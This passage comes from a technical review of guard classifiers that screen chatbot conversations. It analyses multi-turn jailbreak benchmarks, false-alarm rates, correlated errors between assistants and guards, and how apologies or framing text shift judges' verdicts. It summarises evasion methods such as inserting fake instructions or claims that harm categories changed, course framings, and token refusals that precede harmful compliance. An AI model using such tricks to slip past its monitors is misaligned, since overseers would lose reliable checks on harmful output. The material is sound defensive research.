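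In CoSafe, the conversations a guard should flag have more turns than the rest, while in the Crescendo data they have fewer. A classifier that learned to rely on turn count in one dataset would rank conversations in the other backwards. Ozmen and Majumdar recommend reporting results both with and without equalizing conversation length, to show how much of a score depends on it.

They also ran Llama Guard 4 on the shortened conversations. Its AUROC was 0.57 with six turns and 0.49 with the first four, compared with 0.70 and 0.65 for their best combination. They interpret this as a weakness of guards that judge content, but every conversation in the test is an attempt to obtain something harmful, and the labels record only whether the attempt worked. A guard that correctly recognised harmful intent in all of them would have an AUROC of 0.5. The result shows that Llama Guard can't predict which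 attacks will succeed, which is a different task from recognising an attack.

### Conversations compared with single requests

*GUARDSET-X* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 guards on synthetic examples based on more than 150 real safety policies. The policies cover eight areas, including finance, education and cybersecurity. For each unsafe example, a language model wrote a safe one on the same topic. Some examples are single statements or requests, and others are conversations in which the user's purpose emerges gradually.

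Kang and colleagues compared the two formats on examples about computer code and cybersecurity, leaving out five guards with F1 scores below 0.1. Twelve of the remaining 14 guards did better on conversations in the code examples, and 13 did in the cybersecurity examples. Their F1 scores were more than 5% higher on average. The team attributes this to the additional context in the conversations.

That explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't establish it. The conversations contain different text from the single requests, so the harm in them may just be more explicit. A guard also has more chances to detect something suspicious when it screens several messages and their replies. To isolate the value of context, researchers would have to judge the same final message with and without its history, as Sun and colleagues did for DiaSafety.

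The area mattered more than the format for some guards. The table gives F1 and recall, both out of 100, for all formats together.

| Guard | Code F1 | Code recall | Cybersecurity F1 | Cybersecurity recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion parameters | 13.8 | 7.5 | 81.6 | 69.8 |
| Llama Guard 3, 1 billion parameters | 50.0 | 52.0 | 51.8 | 53.3 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 39.0 | 29.0 | 83.5 | 75.9 |
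| WildGuard | 55.0 | 50.3 | 80.2 | 86.2 |
| Granite Guardian, 5 billion parameters | 64.0 | 50.9 | 87.7 | 89.5 |

The larger Llama Guard 3 caught 69.8% of harmful cybersecurity examples but only 7.5% of harmful code examples. The code rules cover risks such as insecure programming and biased software, which a policy written for general chatbots may not mention.

Kang and colleagues also conclude that a smaller guard can match or beat a larger one, partly because the smaller Llama Guard 3 had the higher average F1. But the smaller model's scores look no better than random guessing. Half of the examples are unsafe, so guessing would give precision, recall and F1 of about 50. The smaller model's F1 was between 46 and 52 in every area, and the published figures imply a precision of about 50. The larger model averaged lower because it missed so much harm in some areas, but it was much better than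 guessing in others.

Mishra and colleagues used the same size of Llama Guard 3, so its AUROC of 0.695 on their human-written attacks is weak evidence about the larger Llama Guard models. Its AUROC of 0.996 on their synthetic conversations is also less convincing as a sign of skill, and suggests that those conversations were easy to classify.

A high F1 on ordinary examples doesn't guarantee that a guard can resist deliberate evasion. Kang and colleagues took unsafe examples that five of the best guards had all flagged and added text designed to mislead a guard, such as new instructions for it to follow or a claim that the list of harm categories had changed. Granite Guardian, which had the study's highest F1 on code, then let through 92.8% of the examples on average across the areas, while WildGuard let through 19.8%.

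### Stopping at the first offending reply

Most of these tests give one verdict on a whole conversation, but an operator needs to know when to intervene. *CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a guard for AI companions, chatbots that act as a user's friend or romantic partner. The guard's 13 categories include general harms, such as self-harm, and harms within relationships, such as manipulation and control.

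To find unsafe replies, the team had one language model play a user who pressures the companion. Ten models, including that one, played the companion. The user model was given a detailed character and a behaviour to provoke, while the companion was not told it was being tested. Claude Sonnet 5 then judged whether the companion had shown the behaviour and identified the offending replies. Its verdicts agreed closely with human ones on a sample of 390 dialogues, with a kappa of 0.95.

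On average, 9.8% of one-turn dialogues were unsafe, compared with 28.1% of seven-turn dialogues. A longer dialogue gives the companion more chances to fail, so the increase doesn't mean that each later reply was riskier than the first. But 83.6% of the unsafe seven-turn dialogues had no offending reply in the first turn, so a test that stopped there would have missed most of these failures.

For each unsafe dialogue, the team found the first offending reply, at turn t\*, and made two training examples:

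safe example = turns 1 to t\* − 1

unsafe example = turns 1 to t\*

Suppose a user tells her companion that she is going to a friend's party. The companion's first two replies are kind, and the third reads, "If you cared about me, you'd stay." The safe example ends after the second reply and the unsafe one after the third. Both share the same history through the second reply, so the guard must learn to react to the third. Anything after the third reply is left out because a guard screening the dialogue live would not have it yet. If the first reply is unsafe, there is only an unsafe example.

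These labels reward a guard for waiting until the companion has done something wrong, whereas CRA-Net's training rewards early suspicion by labeling even the innocent opening of a harmful conversation as harmful. Cutting the dialogue also leaves a small length cue, because the unsafe example in every pair is one turn longer than the safe one.

Liao and colleagues compared this approach with training on whole dialogues. They used the same number of examples for both and the same base model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3. The test set has 528 unsafe examples and 329 safe ones. The counts below are calculated from the published rates, and the last row shows the results for a guard that flags everything.

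| Guard | Unsafe examples caught | Safe examples flagged | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on cut dialogues | 390 (73.9%) | 89 (27.1%) | 73.5% | 77.5 |
| Trained on whole dialogues | 424 (80.3%) | 151 (45.9%) | 70.2% | 76.9 |
| Flags everything | 528 (100%) | 329 (100%) | 61.6% | 76.2 |

Cutting the dialogues removed 62 false alarms but added 34 misses. The F1 scores barely reflect this change. Most of the examples are unsafe, so even the useless guard in the last row scores within 1.3 points of the best one.

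The new guard has a clearer advantage in naming the type of harm. Its average F1 across the 13 categories and the safe class was 68.3, compared with 57.2 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 20.2 for the original Llama Guard when the team gave it the same categories. Llama Guard correctly identified no cases of manipulation, control, infidelity or disregard for the user. The new guard scored 78.1 on control but only 24.0 on disregard, where the harm may be only a dismissive tone.

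The improvement partly carried over to real conversations. On 1,391 dialogues from the CompanionHarm dataset, the new guard raised F1 from 27.5 to 42.0. On 2,123 Replika conversations that users had shared on Reddit, it raised F1 from 30.4 to 59.3. Flagging everything would have scored higher on both, at 46.4 and 87.7. This shows that a guard can improve its F1 and still be far from reliable, though it isn't a reason to flag everything.

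All the safe training examples came from dialogues that later turned unsafe. The training set therefore has no conversations in which the companion stays kind for seven turns, although a deployed guard would mostly see such conversations. The 27.1% false-alarm rate also comes from the early turns of conversations that later turned unsafe, where the user was already pressuring the companion. The rate on ordinary companion chat could be much lower.

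### Harmless examples from another source

Huang and colleagues faced a similar choice when they built a test for LLaVAShield, their guard for conversations with text and images. They report that the guard clearly outperformed existing moderation tools. How well this result predicts performance on real conversations depends on which kinds of conversations the guard had to distinguish in the test.

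The unsafe dialogues came from an automated attacker. It began with one of 348 harmful aims and tried different sequences of messages and images, for example by starting with abstract questions or replacing a sensitive word with a picture. A second model scored the assistant's replies from 1 to 5 for harm and for progress towards the aim, and the attacker used these scores to decide which sequences to continue. Filtering left 756 unsafe dialogues. The 2,000 safe dialogues came from an existing dataset of conversations about images.

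A guard could separate many of these dialogues by recognising the automated attacker's style. The team labelled the user's side unsafe in every attack dialogue and safe in every dialogue from the other dataset, so the source of these original examples determines their label. The same concern applies to the human-written test by Mishra and colleagues, which takes its attacks from CoSafe and its harmless conversations from ShareGPT, because the two sets can differ in vocabulary and subject even when the conversations are equally long.

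Some of the extra examples Huang and colleagues created reduce this problem. The rewritten replies make the assistant's side of attack dialogues safe, so the guard can't judge that side by source alone. In other examples, the team removed the violated rule from the policy and changed the label to safe. The same conversation could then be unsafe under one policy and safe under another, and only a guard that uses the policy would get both right. A score on these pairs would be more informative than an average over the whole test set, because the source stays the same while the correct answer changes.

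### False alarms on ordinary conversations

Setting a guard's threshold by how many attacks it catches can make it flag far too many ordinary conversations. Mishra and colleagues set CRA-Net's threshold to catch 90% of synthetic attacks, then ran it on 1,000 ShareGPT conversations. It flagged 20% of the conversations when trained on three kinds of attack and 80% when trained on five. The version trained to ignore the kind of attack flagged all 1,000.

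The team then set the threshold on the ShareGPT conversations instead. The version that had flagged everything now flagged none of the 1,000 conversations and still caught every synthetic attack in the test. However, the team measured false alarms on the same conversations it had used to choose the threshold, so the rate on new conversations could be higher. Even in a fresh sample of 1,000, zero false alarms would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.3%. To confirm a rate as low as the 0.05% of traffic that Anthropic's exchange classifier flagged, researchers would need about 6,000 harmless conversations with no false alarms.

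Longer conversations also give a guard more opportunities to be wrong. If a guard checked a conversation after every message, with a 1% chance of a false alarm each time and independent errors, a harmless conversation with 50 messages would have a 39% chance of at least one false alarm. Errors within a conversation are usually correlated, so the real figure would be lower, but still higher than the rate for a single check. CRA-Net has the same problem because it keeps the highest score from any turn. A false-alarm rate means little unless the researchers say whether it is per message or per conversation, and how long the conversations were.

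The attacks in these studies are too short to show whether guards miss more harm as conversations grow. They have at most eight user turns in the tests by Mishra and colleagues and by Ozmen and Majumdar, and at most seven in CompanionSafe. The closest evidence comes from the synthetic attacks that hide a harmful request between long harmless messages. Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard both ranked those perfectly (AUROC 1.0), which is encouraging for short conversations, but a guard that reads hundreds of messages has far more irrelevant text to sort through.

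Operators can measure false alarms on their own traffic, but a fall in the number of flags is only indirect evidence that false alarms have fallen. After Anthropic retrained Claude Fable 5's biology classifier, for example, hand-overs dropped by 85%. Suppose the old classifier handed over 1,000 conversations and the new one hands over 150. If the other 850 were all harmless, the retraining only removed false alarms, but if 50 of them were harmful, it also added 50 misses. To tell these cases apart, an operator has to label a sample of the conversations that the new classifier lets through.

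## What it means to inherit or amplify an assistant's error

A guard and an assistant can both get the same conversation wrong for unrelated reasons. Suppose a user writes, "Write a sweet text that'll get my grandad to read me the code his bank just sent him." The assistant writes the text, and the guard labels the exchange safe. If the user plans to steal his grandfather's money, both are wrong.

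The request may just be hard to judge. Many people help elderly relatives with online banking, and a careful human moderator might pass it too. In that case the errors are coincident, and the guard would have missed the harm whatever the assistant replied. Alternatively, the guard might flag the request when it reads it alone but pass it when a warm, helpful reply follows. Or perhaps both models learned from examples in which requests about family were nearly always harmless, so both miss harmful requests of this kind.

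A guard inherits an error when it makes a mistake because the assistant's mistaken reply is in the text it reads, or because the two models share a flaw from common weights or training data. If both models get a case wrong only because it is hard, their errors are coincidental, not inherited. A guard amplifies an assistant's error when it makes that error more frequent or more damaging than it would be without the guard. These are working definitions, and most research measures only correlated errors, which include both coincidental and inherited ones.

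The guard can inherit false alarms in the same way. If an assistant refuses a harmless question, the guard may flag the question because of the refusal.

### How many harmful replies get past both

A harmful reply reaches the user only if the assistant writes it and the guard misses it:

P(harmful reply gets through) = P(assistant errs) × P(guard misses, given that the assistant erred)

The second factor is a different quantity from the guard's overall miss rate, which people often use in its place. Suppose users send 1,000 harmful requests. The assistant wrongly complies with 100, and the guard, which should flag all 1,000 exchanges, misses 200. The table shows two ways those 200 misses could be distributed across the exchanges.

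| | Missed among the assistant's 100 errors | Missed among the other 900 | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses independent of the assistant's errors | 20 (20%) | 180 (20%) | 200 |
| Misses concentrated on the assistant's errors | 60 (60%) | 140 (about 16%) | 200 |

The guard has 80% recall in both rows, but three times as many harmful replies get through in the second. Reporting only recall would hide this difference.

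The gap widens as a developer adds more safeguards. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they are perfectly correlated, they all do so 10% of the time, so nine of the safeguards add nothing.

Real guards can come close to the second row. Karne sent Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT 647 harmful requests that stated their aim plainly. The model answered 71 of them at least once in eight attempts. Four guards judged the same requests, each with its threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary prompts. The last two columns below are calculated from the published rates.

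| Guard | Missed, of requests the model refused | Missed, of requests the model answered | Answered requests that got past the guard | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 17% | 65% | 46 | 16 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 22% | 61% | 43 | 18 |
| Qwen3Guard | 9% | 31% | 22 | 8 |
| WildGuard | 11% | 27% | 19 | 9 |

Every guard let through at least twice as many of the requests the assistant answered as it would have if its errors were independent of the assistant's. The guards read only the requests, so the assistant's replies can't have misled them. Karne attributes the overlap to both the assistant and the guards treating blunt phrasing as a sign of harm. Retraining a guard on reworded requests removed much of the weakness, which suggests that these cases could be judged correctly. The experiment doesn't show whether the models learned to rely on blunt phrasing from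 shared training data.

### Hard cases and correlated models

The assistant's and the guard's errors can overlap simply because both do worse on hard requests. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 requests are hard and 800 are easy. The assistant errs on 80 hard and 20 easy ones, and the guard misses 60% of the hard ones and 10% of the easy ones. The overall rates are the same as before. Even if the errors are independent within each group, the guard misses 48 of the assistant's errors on hard requests and 2 on easy ones, so 50 harmful replies get through instead of 20. If an operator observed 60, difficulty would explain 30 of the 40 beyond the original 20.

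Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In 1986, Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven programmers each wrote a program from the same requirements, and each program went through a million tests. Many failed on the same inputs. As Ganssle recounts on his engineering blog, the researchers rejected the assumption of independence at the 99% confidence level.

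The label can also be wrong. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), 37 language models answered more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions. On seven of them, at least 36 models chose the same "wrong" answer, and six of those questions had an incorrect answer key or more than one correct option. If a guard and an assistant both disagree with a test's label, the label is worth rechecking.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tried to measure how much of the overlap comes from difficulty. The study covers screens that approve or block an AI agent's actions, such as deleting a database, and includes 560 actions that the screens should have blocked. Two judges built on Claude models each missed 10.5% of these. If their errors were independent, about 1.1% of the actions would have got past both judges, but 5.2% did. A set of 174 text-matching rules missed 13.4% on its own.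 Only 1.3% got past both the rules and one of the Claude judges, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent.

Yang scored each action's difficulty by how many of the other screens missed it. Difficulty explained between 31.8% and 61.8% of the judges' excess joint misses, depending on which screens the score included and whether sending an action to a human counted as a catch. Yang concludes that the data can't establish how much of the excess difficulty explains, and that the unexplained remainder doesn't prove a shared mechanism.

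Yang also converts the overlap into an equivalent number of independent layers. For two layers with miss rates p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub>,

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(√(p<sub>1</sub>p<sub>2</sub>))

Two independent layers score 2. The two Claude judges scored 1.32, and the rules combined with that Claude judge scored 2.06. In the invented example above, where 60 of 1,000 harmful requests get past both the assistant and the guard, the pair scores 1.44. The lowest possible score there is 1.18 rather than 1, because the two miss rates differ.

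Choosing a guard from another company may not help much. Pairing Yang's DeepSeek judge with the other judges gave scores of 1.31 to 1.43, compared with 1.21 to 1.32 for pairs of Claude models. The rules were much more independent, but they missed 52.9% of harmful actions in a set about cloud services, which they weren't written for.

Larger studies of general knowledge also find that unrelated models make similar mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. Across 349 models on another, it was 42% compared with 13%. Having the same developer added only 2.2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 6.6 on the second, and having the same architecture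 added another 7.6 on the second. Most of the overlap was therefore present even between models with no obvious relationship. It was larger for more accurate models.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar result for forecasts. On 568 yes-or-no questions, the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had pairwise correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. These figures are less certain because the models may have seen some of the outcomes in training.

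A guard usually chooses between "safe" and "unsafe", so two models that are both wrong must agree. A more suitable measure is error consistency, which Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use as the starting point for their own metric:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two models agree when both are right or both are wrong. In the invented example, the assistant is right 90% of the time and the guard 80%, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. If the misses are concentrated on the assistant's errors, both are right on 760 requests and both wrong on 60, which gives an agreement of 0.82. The error consistency is then (0.82 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74) = 0.31, compared with 0 if the errors are independent.

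Goel and colleagues also found that models acting as judges favoured answers from models similar to themselves. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama scored 51% on a multiple-choice version of the test and the smaller Qwen model scored 41%. The preference remained when they controlled for accuracy across nine judges. Kim and colleagues explain that this can happen without deliberate favouritism, because a judge that makes the same mistake as the model it is judging will mark the wrong answer as right.

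### Testing for inheritance

Researchers can test whether a reply caused the guard's error by changing the reply and keeping the request fixed. The simplest change is to remove the reply. If a guard flags the request about the grandfather's bank code on its own but passes it with the reply attached, the reply changed the verdict. This test works well when the assistant wrongly complied, because the correct verdict is "unsafe" with or without the reply.

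Researchers can also replace the reply. If the guard is judging the user's message, swapping the helpful text for a refusal is informative. If it is judging the reply, a refusal would change the correct answer, so the new reply should give the same harmful help in a different tone. A third option is to keep the words and change their apparent author, for example by pasting the reply into a user message. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) uses this design to study models that judge their own actions.

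*RAG Makes Guardrails Unsafe?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) provides a method for counting the changes. The researchers kept each request or reply fixed, added five Wikipedia passages to the guard's input, and measured the flip rate, the share of verdicts that changed. On average, three Llama Guard models and two gpt-oss models changed 10.9% of their verdicts on requests and 8.4% on replies. Llama Guard 4 changed 24% of its verdicts on requests.

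The flip rate is easy to measure because it needs no correct labels, but it doesn't show whether a change was for the better. Suppose a guard screens 100 conversations in which the assistant wrongly complied with a request. When it reads only the requests, it flags 70. When it also reads the replies, it drops 25 of those flags and adds 10 new ones, so it flags 55. The flip rate is 35%, but only the 25 dropped flags could be inherited errors.

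Even those need a control, because any extra text can change a verdict. When She and colleagues replaced the relevant passages with random ones, the flip rate on replies fell by only 1.4 to 2.6 points for four of the five guards. A test for inheritance should therefore include an unrelated reply of similar length. Only errors beyond those the unrelated reply causes can be attributed to the assistant's mistake.

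If the suspected cause is shared weights or training data, changing the reply won't reveal it. Researchers need to compare related and unrelated guards on the same text, and preferably to use two assistants, since one guard may simply be better than the other. Suppose guard A is related to assistant A, and guard B to neither assistant:

| | Misses among assistant A's errors | Misses among assistant B's errors |
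|---|---|---|
| Guard A | 50% | 30% |
| Guard B | 40% | 35% |

Assistant A's errors are 5 points harder for guard B but 20 points harder for guard A. The extra 15 points can't come from a general difference in difficulty or in the guards' quality, so a flaw shared by assistant A and guard A is a plausible cause. This explanation would be more convincing if the same pattern appeared with several pairs of models.

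Replies from seven assistants hint that models in the same family share flaws. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) sent the same 6,000 prompts to models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. On 43 prompts, all three Gemma models gave a harmful reply and none of the other four did. If the Gemma models' errors were independent, we would expect all three to fail together on only about one prompt, given their individual failure rates. Some of this overlap is explained by the Gemma models' lower resistance to giving harmful replies, since they failed more often in general. The study also compared assistants with each other, not with guards.

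### The argument for inheritance and the main objection

The argument that a dialogue guard will inherit errors through the reply has four premises:

1. The guard's verdict depends on everything it reads, including the assistant's replies.
2. Assistants usually help with harmless requests and refuse harmful ones, so a helpful reply is evidence that the request was harmless.
3. A guard trained on such conversations learns to use this evidence.
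4. When the assistant wrongly complies, the evidence is misleading.

It follows that the guard will miss more of the assistant's errors than it would without the replies.

Results from She et al. support the first premise, since even irrelevant text changed verdicts. Simple arithmetic supports the second. Suppose an assistant receives 1,000 harmful requests and 1,000 harmless ones, and complies with 100 of the harmful requests and 950 of the harmless ones. Before the guard sees the reply, the chance that a request is harmful is 50%. Among the requests the assistant complied with, it is 100 in 1,050, or 9.5%. Trusting the assistant is therefore a good rule on average, but it fails on the harmful requests the assistant complied with, which are the cases an operator installs a guard to catch.

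The third premise is less certain. Training data for guards often includes replies that wrongly comply with a request and are labeled "unsafe". These examples train the guard not to treat a helpful reply as evidence that the request was safe. How much a helpful reply still influences the guard will depend on the number and variety of these examples. Lin and colleagues' experiment on first messages also suggests that the influence is small, because adding the chatbot's reply barely changed their classifier's score.

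Someone could accept all four premises and still reject the conclusion, because when an assistant wrongly complies, the guard also sees the harmful reply. That reply may spell out what the request only hinted at, perhaps as numbered steps. The explicit content could easily outweigh any effect the assistant's tone has in making the exchange seem safe.

Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues provide good evidence for this objection. They tested guards on 6,998 prompt-and-reply pairs, of which about 249 contained a harmful reply. Without extra training, WildGuard's area under the precision-recall curve was 0.041 when it read the prompt alone and 0.615 when it also read the reply. Llama Guard 3's rose from 0.037 to 0.252. After fine-tuning on similar pairs, Llama Guard scored 0.052 without the reply and 0.885 with it.

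The fine-tuned comparison somewhat exaggerates the benefit of seeing replies, because the team trained the guard with replies and then tested it without them. More importantly, the labels describe the reply, so if the assistant refuses a dangerous request and a guard that sees only the prompt flags it, the test counts the flag as a false alarm.

In the same results, both guards caught fewer harmful cases when they saw the assistant's reply as well as the prompt. Before fine-tuning, Llama Guard's recall fell from 73.1% (about 182 of the 249 harmful cases) to 44.6% (about 111). WildGuard's fell from 83.9% to 73.5%. Both guards became far more precise, so they separated harmful from harmless exchanges better overall, but they also let the assistant's wrong compliance through in some cases they would have flagged from the prompt alone.

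Inheritance would produce this pattern, but there are other explanations. A guard may apply a different standard when it judges a reply. Some of the prompts were also attempts to override the assistant's instructions, and complying with them may not break any rule in the guard's policy. The loss is not inevitable, since Llama Guard caught 87.6% with the reply and 85.1% without it after fine-tuning.

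The objection is also weaker when the reply looks harmless. Advice to switch a parent's bank statements to paperless contains no dangerous text, and a guard that judges a later user message may treat it as ordinary background. To separate the information in a reply from its reassuring effect, researchers would have to vary only the presentation of the same harmful content, for example by adding apologies like those that affected some of Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's judges.

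### How a guard can amplify an error

A guard that only blocks replies can't make the assistant comply with more harmful requests. At worst, it misses all 100 of the assistant's errors in the first example, and users receive the same 100 harmful replies as without a guard. Inherited misses make the guard less useful, but they amplify the assistant's errors only if people or a training process act on the guard's verdicts.

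An operator might amplify the assistant's errors by relying on the guard's reported overall recall. Suppose the operator loosens the assistant's safety training to reduce wrong refusals, and the assistant now complies with 200 requests it should refuse, up from 100. If the guard's reported recall is 80%, the operator expects 40 of these to get through. But if the guard misses 60% of the assistant's errors, 120 get through, which is more than the original 100 with no guard.

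A guard can also amplify an error by making its consequences worse. For example, a nurse asks which dose of a drug is dangerous, and the assistant wrongly refuses to answer. Without a guard, she only misses that answer. If a guard treats the refusal as a sign of bad intent and flags her account, she may also face a review or lose access.

The most serious form is a loop in which developers train the assistant on the guard's verdicts, rewarding replies the guard labels safe and discouraging the rest. Suppose the guard catches all 40 of the assistant's errors about weapons but misses all 60 about defrauding relatives. Training then teaches the assistant to refuse the weapons requests and keep helping with the frauds. By the guard's count, harmful replies fall from 40 to zero, but the true number falls from 100 to 60 at best. If the new assistant helps with more frauds than before, the loop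 has amplified that kind of error, even if the total is lower.

In a simplified version of this loop, where each reward and each penalty has an equal effect, any kind of error that the guard misses more than half the time will become more common. A guard that misses 20% of every kind of error would make them all less common. But if the guard has the same overall miss rate and its misses are concentrated on a few topics, it could make the assistant worse on those topics. If developers also retrain the guard on replies it has already labelled safe, these misses may become harder to correct.

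*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an extreme case in software, where one model writes the code, defends it and tests it. A flaw in the model's blind spot gets into the code and passes both the defence and the tests, and the only assurance comes from the same model's verdicts. Goel and colleagues found a related effect in training experiments, where a strong model gained more from a weaker model's labels on tasks where the two models differed more. Those tasks tested general abilities, not safety, but an assistant likewise gains less from a guard that shares its mistakes. To detect such a loop, developers need people or an unrelated model to label a sample of the replies that the guard passed, because the guard's own flag rate will look better whether or not it shares the assistant's mistakes.

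## How the assistant's replies sway the guard's verdict

A guard's verdict can depend on the wording of the assistant's reply as well as its content. Researchers usually test this by adding a sentence to a reply, or changing its style, and checking whether the verdict on that reply changes. Far fewer studies test the effect of earlier replies, although a dialogue guard, unlike a single-message classifier, reads them too.

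### An apology before the same answer

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested 11 language models as safety judges, using 4,606 answers to 576 prompts on subjects such as misinformation, toxicity and self-harm. They altered the answers in four ways that should not affect safety:

- an apology at the start, with a statement that the chatbot cannot respond
- a made-up source for the content
- an offer of other help at the end
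- a longer wording with the same meaning

Assistants often apologise when they refuse and then offer to help with something else, so apologies and offers of help are common in safe answers. A judge that has learned to associate such phrases with safety may favour a harmful answer that contains one.

In the first test, the judge compared each answer with its altered copy and said which was safer, or that they were equally safe. The correct verdict was always a tie. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the judge preferred the altered copy, minus the percentage in which it preferred the original. A judge that chose the altered copy in 70 of 100 pairs and the original in 10 would score 60.

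In the second test, which was closer to normal use, the judge compared answers from two different models. The researchers altered all of one model's answers and measured how much its win rate changed. They also checked whether the order of the two answers mattered. Each cell in the table gives the tie test result and then the change in win rate, in percentage points. Positive numbers favour the altered answer or, in the last column, the answer shown first.

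| Judge | Apology | Made-up source | Offer of help | Longer wording | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 97 / 15 | −10 / −3 | −14 / 0 | −25 / −1 | 5 / −4 |
| GPT-4o | 83 / 13 | −4 / −7 | 0 / 0 | −14 / −1 | 0 / −15 |
| GPT-4o mini | 76 / 12 | −7 / −5 | 2 / 0 | −9 / −1 | 1 / −23 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 67 / 10 | −16 / −5 | 10 / 1 | −12 / −1 | −11 / −29 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 46 / 4 | −4 / 0 | −17 / −1 | −5 / 0 | −1 / −16 |
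| Llama 3 70B | 66 / 6 | −19 / 0 | 5 / 1 | 8 / 0 | 9 / 18 |
| Llama 3 8B | 48 / 12 | 2 / −1 | −1 / −1 | 1 / 0 | 64 / 4 |
| Mistral 8x7B | 40 / 5 | −9 / −5 | 2 / 2 | −22 / −2 | 1 / −1 |
| Mistral Large | 39 / 1 | −3 / −5 | 0 / 0 | −5 / −1 | 0 / −12 |
| Command R Plus | −2 / 1 | −2 / −1 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 13 |
| Command R | −49 / −8 | −48 / −8 | −4 / 0 | 8 / −1 | −36 / 0 |

When two answers contained the same harmful text but one opened with an apology, GPT-4 Turbo almost always rated the apologetic one safer. The effect shrank to 15 points when the answers also differed in content. Made-up sources tended to count against an answer, and offers of help had almost no effect on win rates. Command R rated apologetic answers less safe, so the direction of the bias depends on the judge.

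Random variation doesn't explain the larger shifts, because no judge's win rates moved by more than 0.6 points when the researchers repeated the same comparisons. GPT-4 Turbo changed the most votes, at 5.7%. The larger models generally agreed with human annotators more often than the smaller ones did, but they weren't consistently better at ignoring the alterations.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also tried three juries of judges, which decided by majority vote. One contained the larger model from each family and another the smaller models. The third contained only Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, chosen for their accuracy, robustness and opposite preferences about order. This last jury was the most robust of the three and much less sensitive than most individual judges, but apologies and order still affected it. Apologies may still have had an effect because two of its three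 members favoured them and could outvote the third.

These judges were mostly general chat models choosing between two answers, whereas a deployed guard scores one reply against a threshold. Suppose an apology lowers a harmful reply's risk score from 0.95 to 0.90. A judge comparing the two versions could prefer the apologetic one every time, while a guard with a threshold of 0.5 would block both. The 97-point result is therefore weak evidence of how many harmful replies an apology would get past a guard.

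### The same idea tested on deployed guards

*Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested whether text added around a reply changes a judge's verdict. The study placed a fixed passage before or after each of 300 harmful replies and 300 refusals from JailbreakBench, a public collection of jailbreak attempts, without changing the reply itself. Eight judges, including two guards built for moderation, Llama Guard 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, gave a verdict on every version.

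The table shows how many of each judge's correct verdicts became wrong when the researchers added the passage.

| Added passage | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama Guard 4 | gpt-oss-safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harmful replies* | | | | |
| A brief refusal, then a hypothetical framing | 19.9% | 0.4% | 8.3% | 0.3% |
| A claim that the material is for a course | 1.0% | 0.0% | 12.3% | 0.3% |
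| A reflection on the ethics of the request | 4.8% | 0.0% | 3.6% | 0.3% |
| A closing warning not to try it | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| *Refusals* | | | | |
| A lecture on how dangerous such requests are | 0.4% | 1.8% | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| A phrase announcing the requested information | 1.9% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.8% |

The course framing moved 34 of Llama Guard 4's verdicts on harmful replies from unsafe to safe and one the other way. Random variation would have moved similar numbers in each direction. The errors were also stable, since the guard marked the same 11.9% of the replies safe in all three repeat runs. By contrast, no passage changed more than 1.2% of gpt-oss-safeguard's correct verdicts, which is less than the 1.5% that changed when it ran again on the same text.

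The two guards differ greatly, and a judge's instructions also matter. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to ignore tone and framing and look only for usable harmful content, the effect of the brief refusal fell from 19.9% to 1.7%. The original instructions had already warned that a refusal followed by harmful detail was unsafe, but that warning alone did not prevent the larger effect.

A claim about a course is arguably not purely a matter of style, because it adds information about the reply's purpose. Zhou and colleagues therefore separated passages that made such claims from those that only changed the tone. The tone-only passages changed only 1.7% of Llama Guard 4's correct verdicts on average, and the evidence that individual passages made the guard more lenient was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Changes of tone can also help. With the closing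 warning added, Llama Guard 4 caught 16 harmful replies that it had otherwise missed.

*Know Thy Judge* (2025) used a language model to rewrite replies as lists, news reports or stories while keeping their meaning. Human judgements barely changed, but stories made safety judges less accurate and lists made them slightly more accurate. The changes were smaller for Llama Guard.

An assistant might well open a reply with a token refusal or an ethical reflection and then comply anyway. That opening could make the guard more likely to miss the assistant's error. The size of the effect depends heavily on the guard, and none of these experiments changed an earlier turn in the conversation.

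### Replies from different assistants

A guard may also be more reliable with one assistant's replies than with another's. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues tested nine guards on 12 datasets to see whether the guards' confidence matched their accuracy. If a well-calibrated guard gives 100 verdicts with 90% confidence, about 90 of them should be right.

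They measured this with the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the verdicts into bands by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

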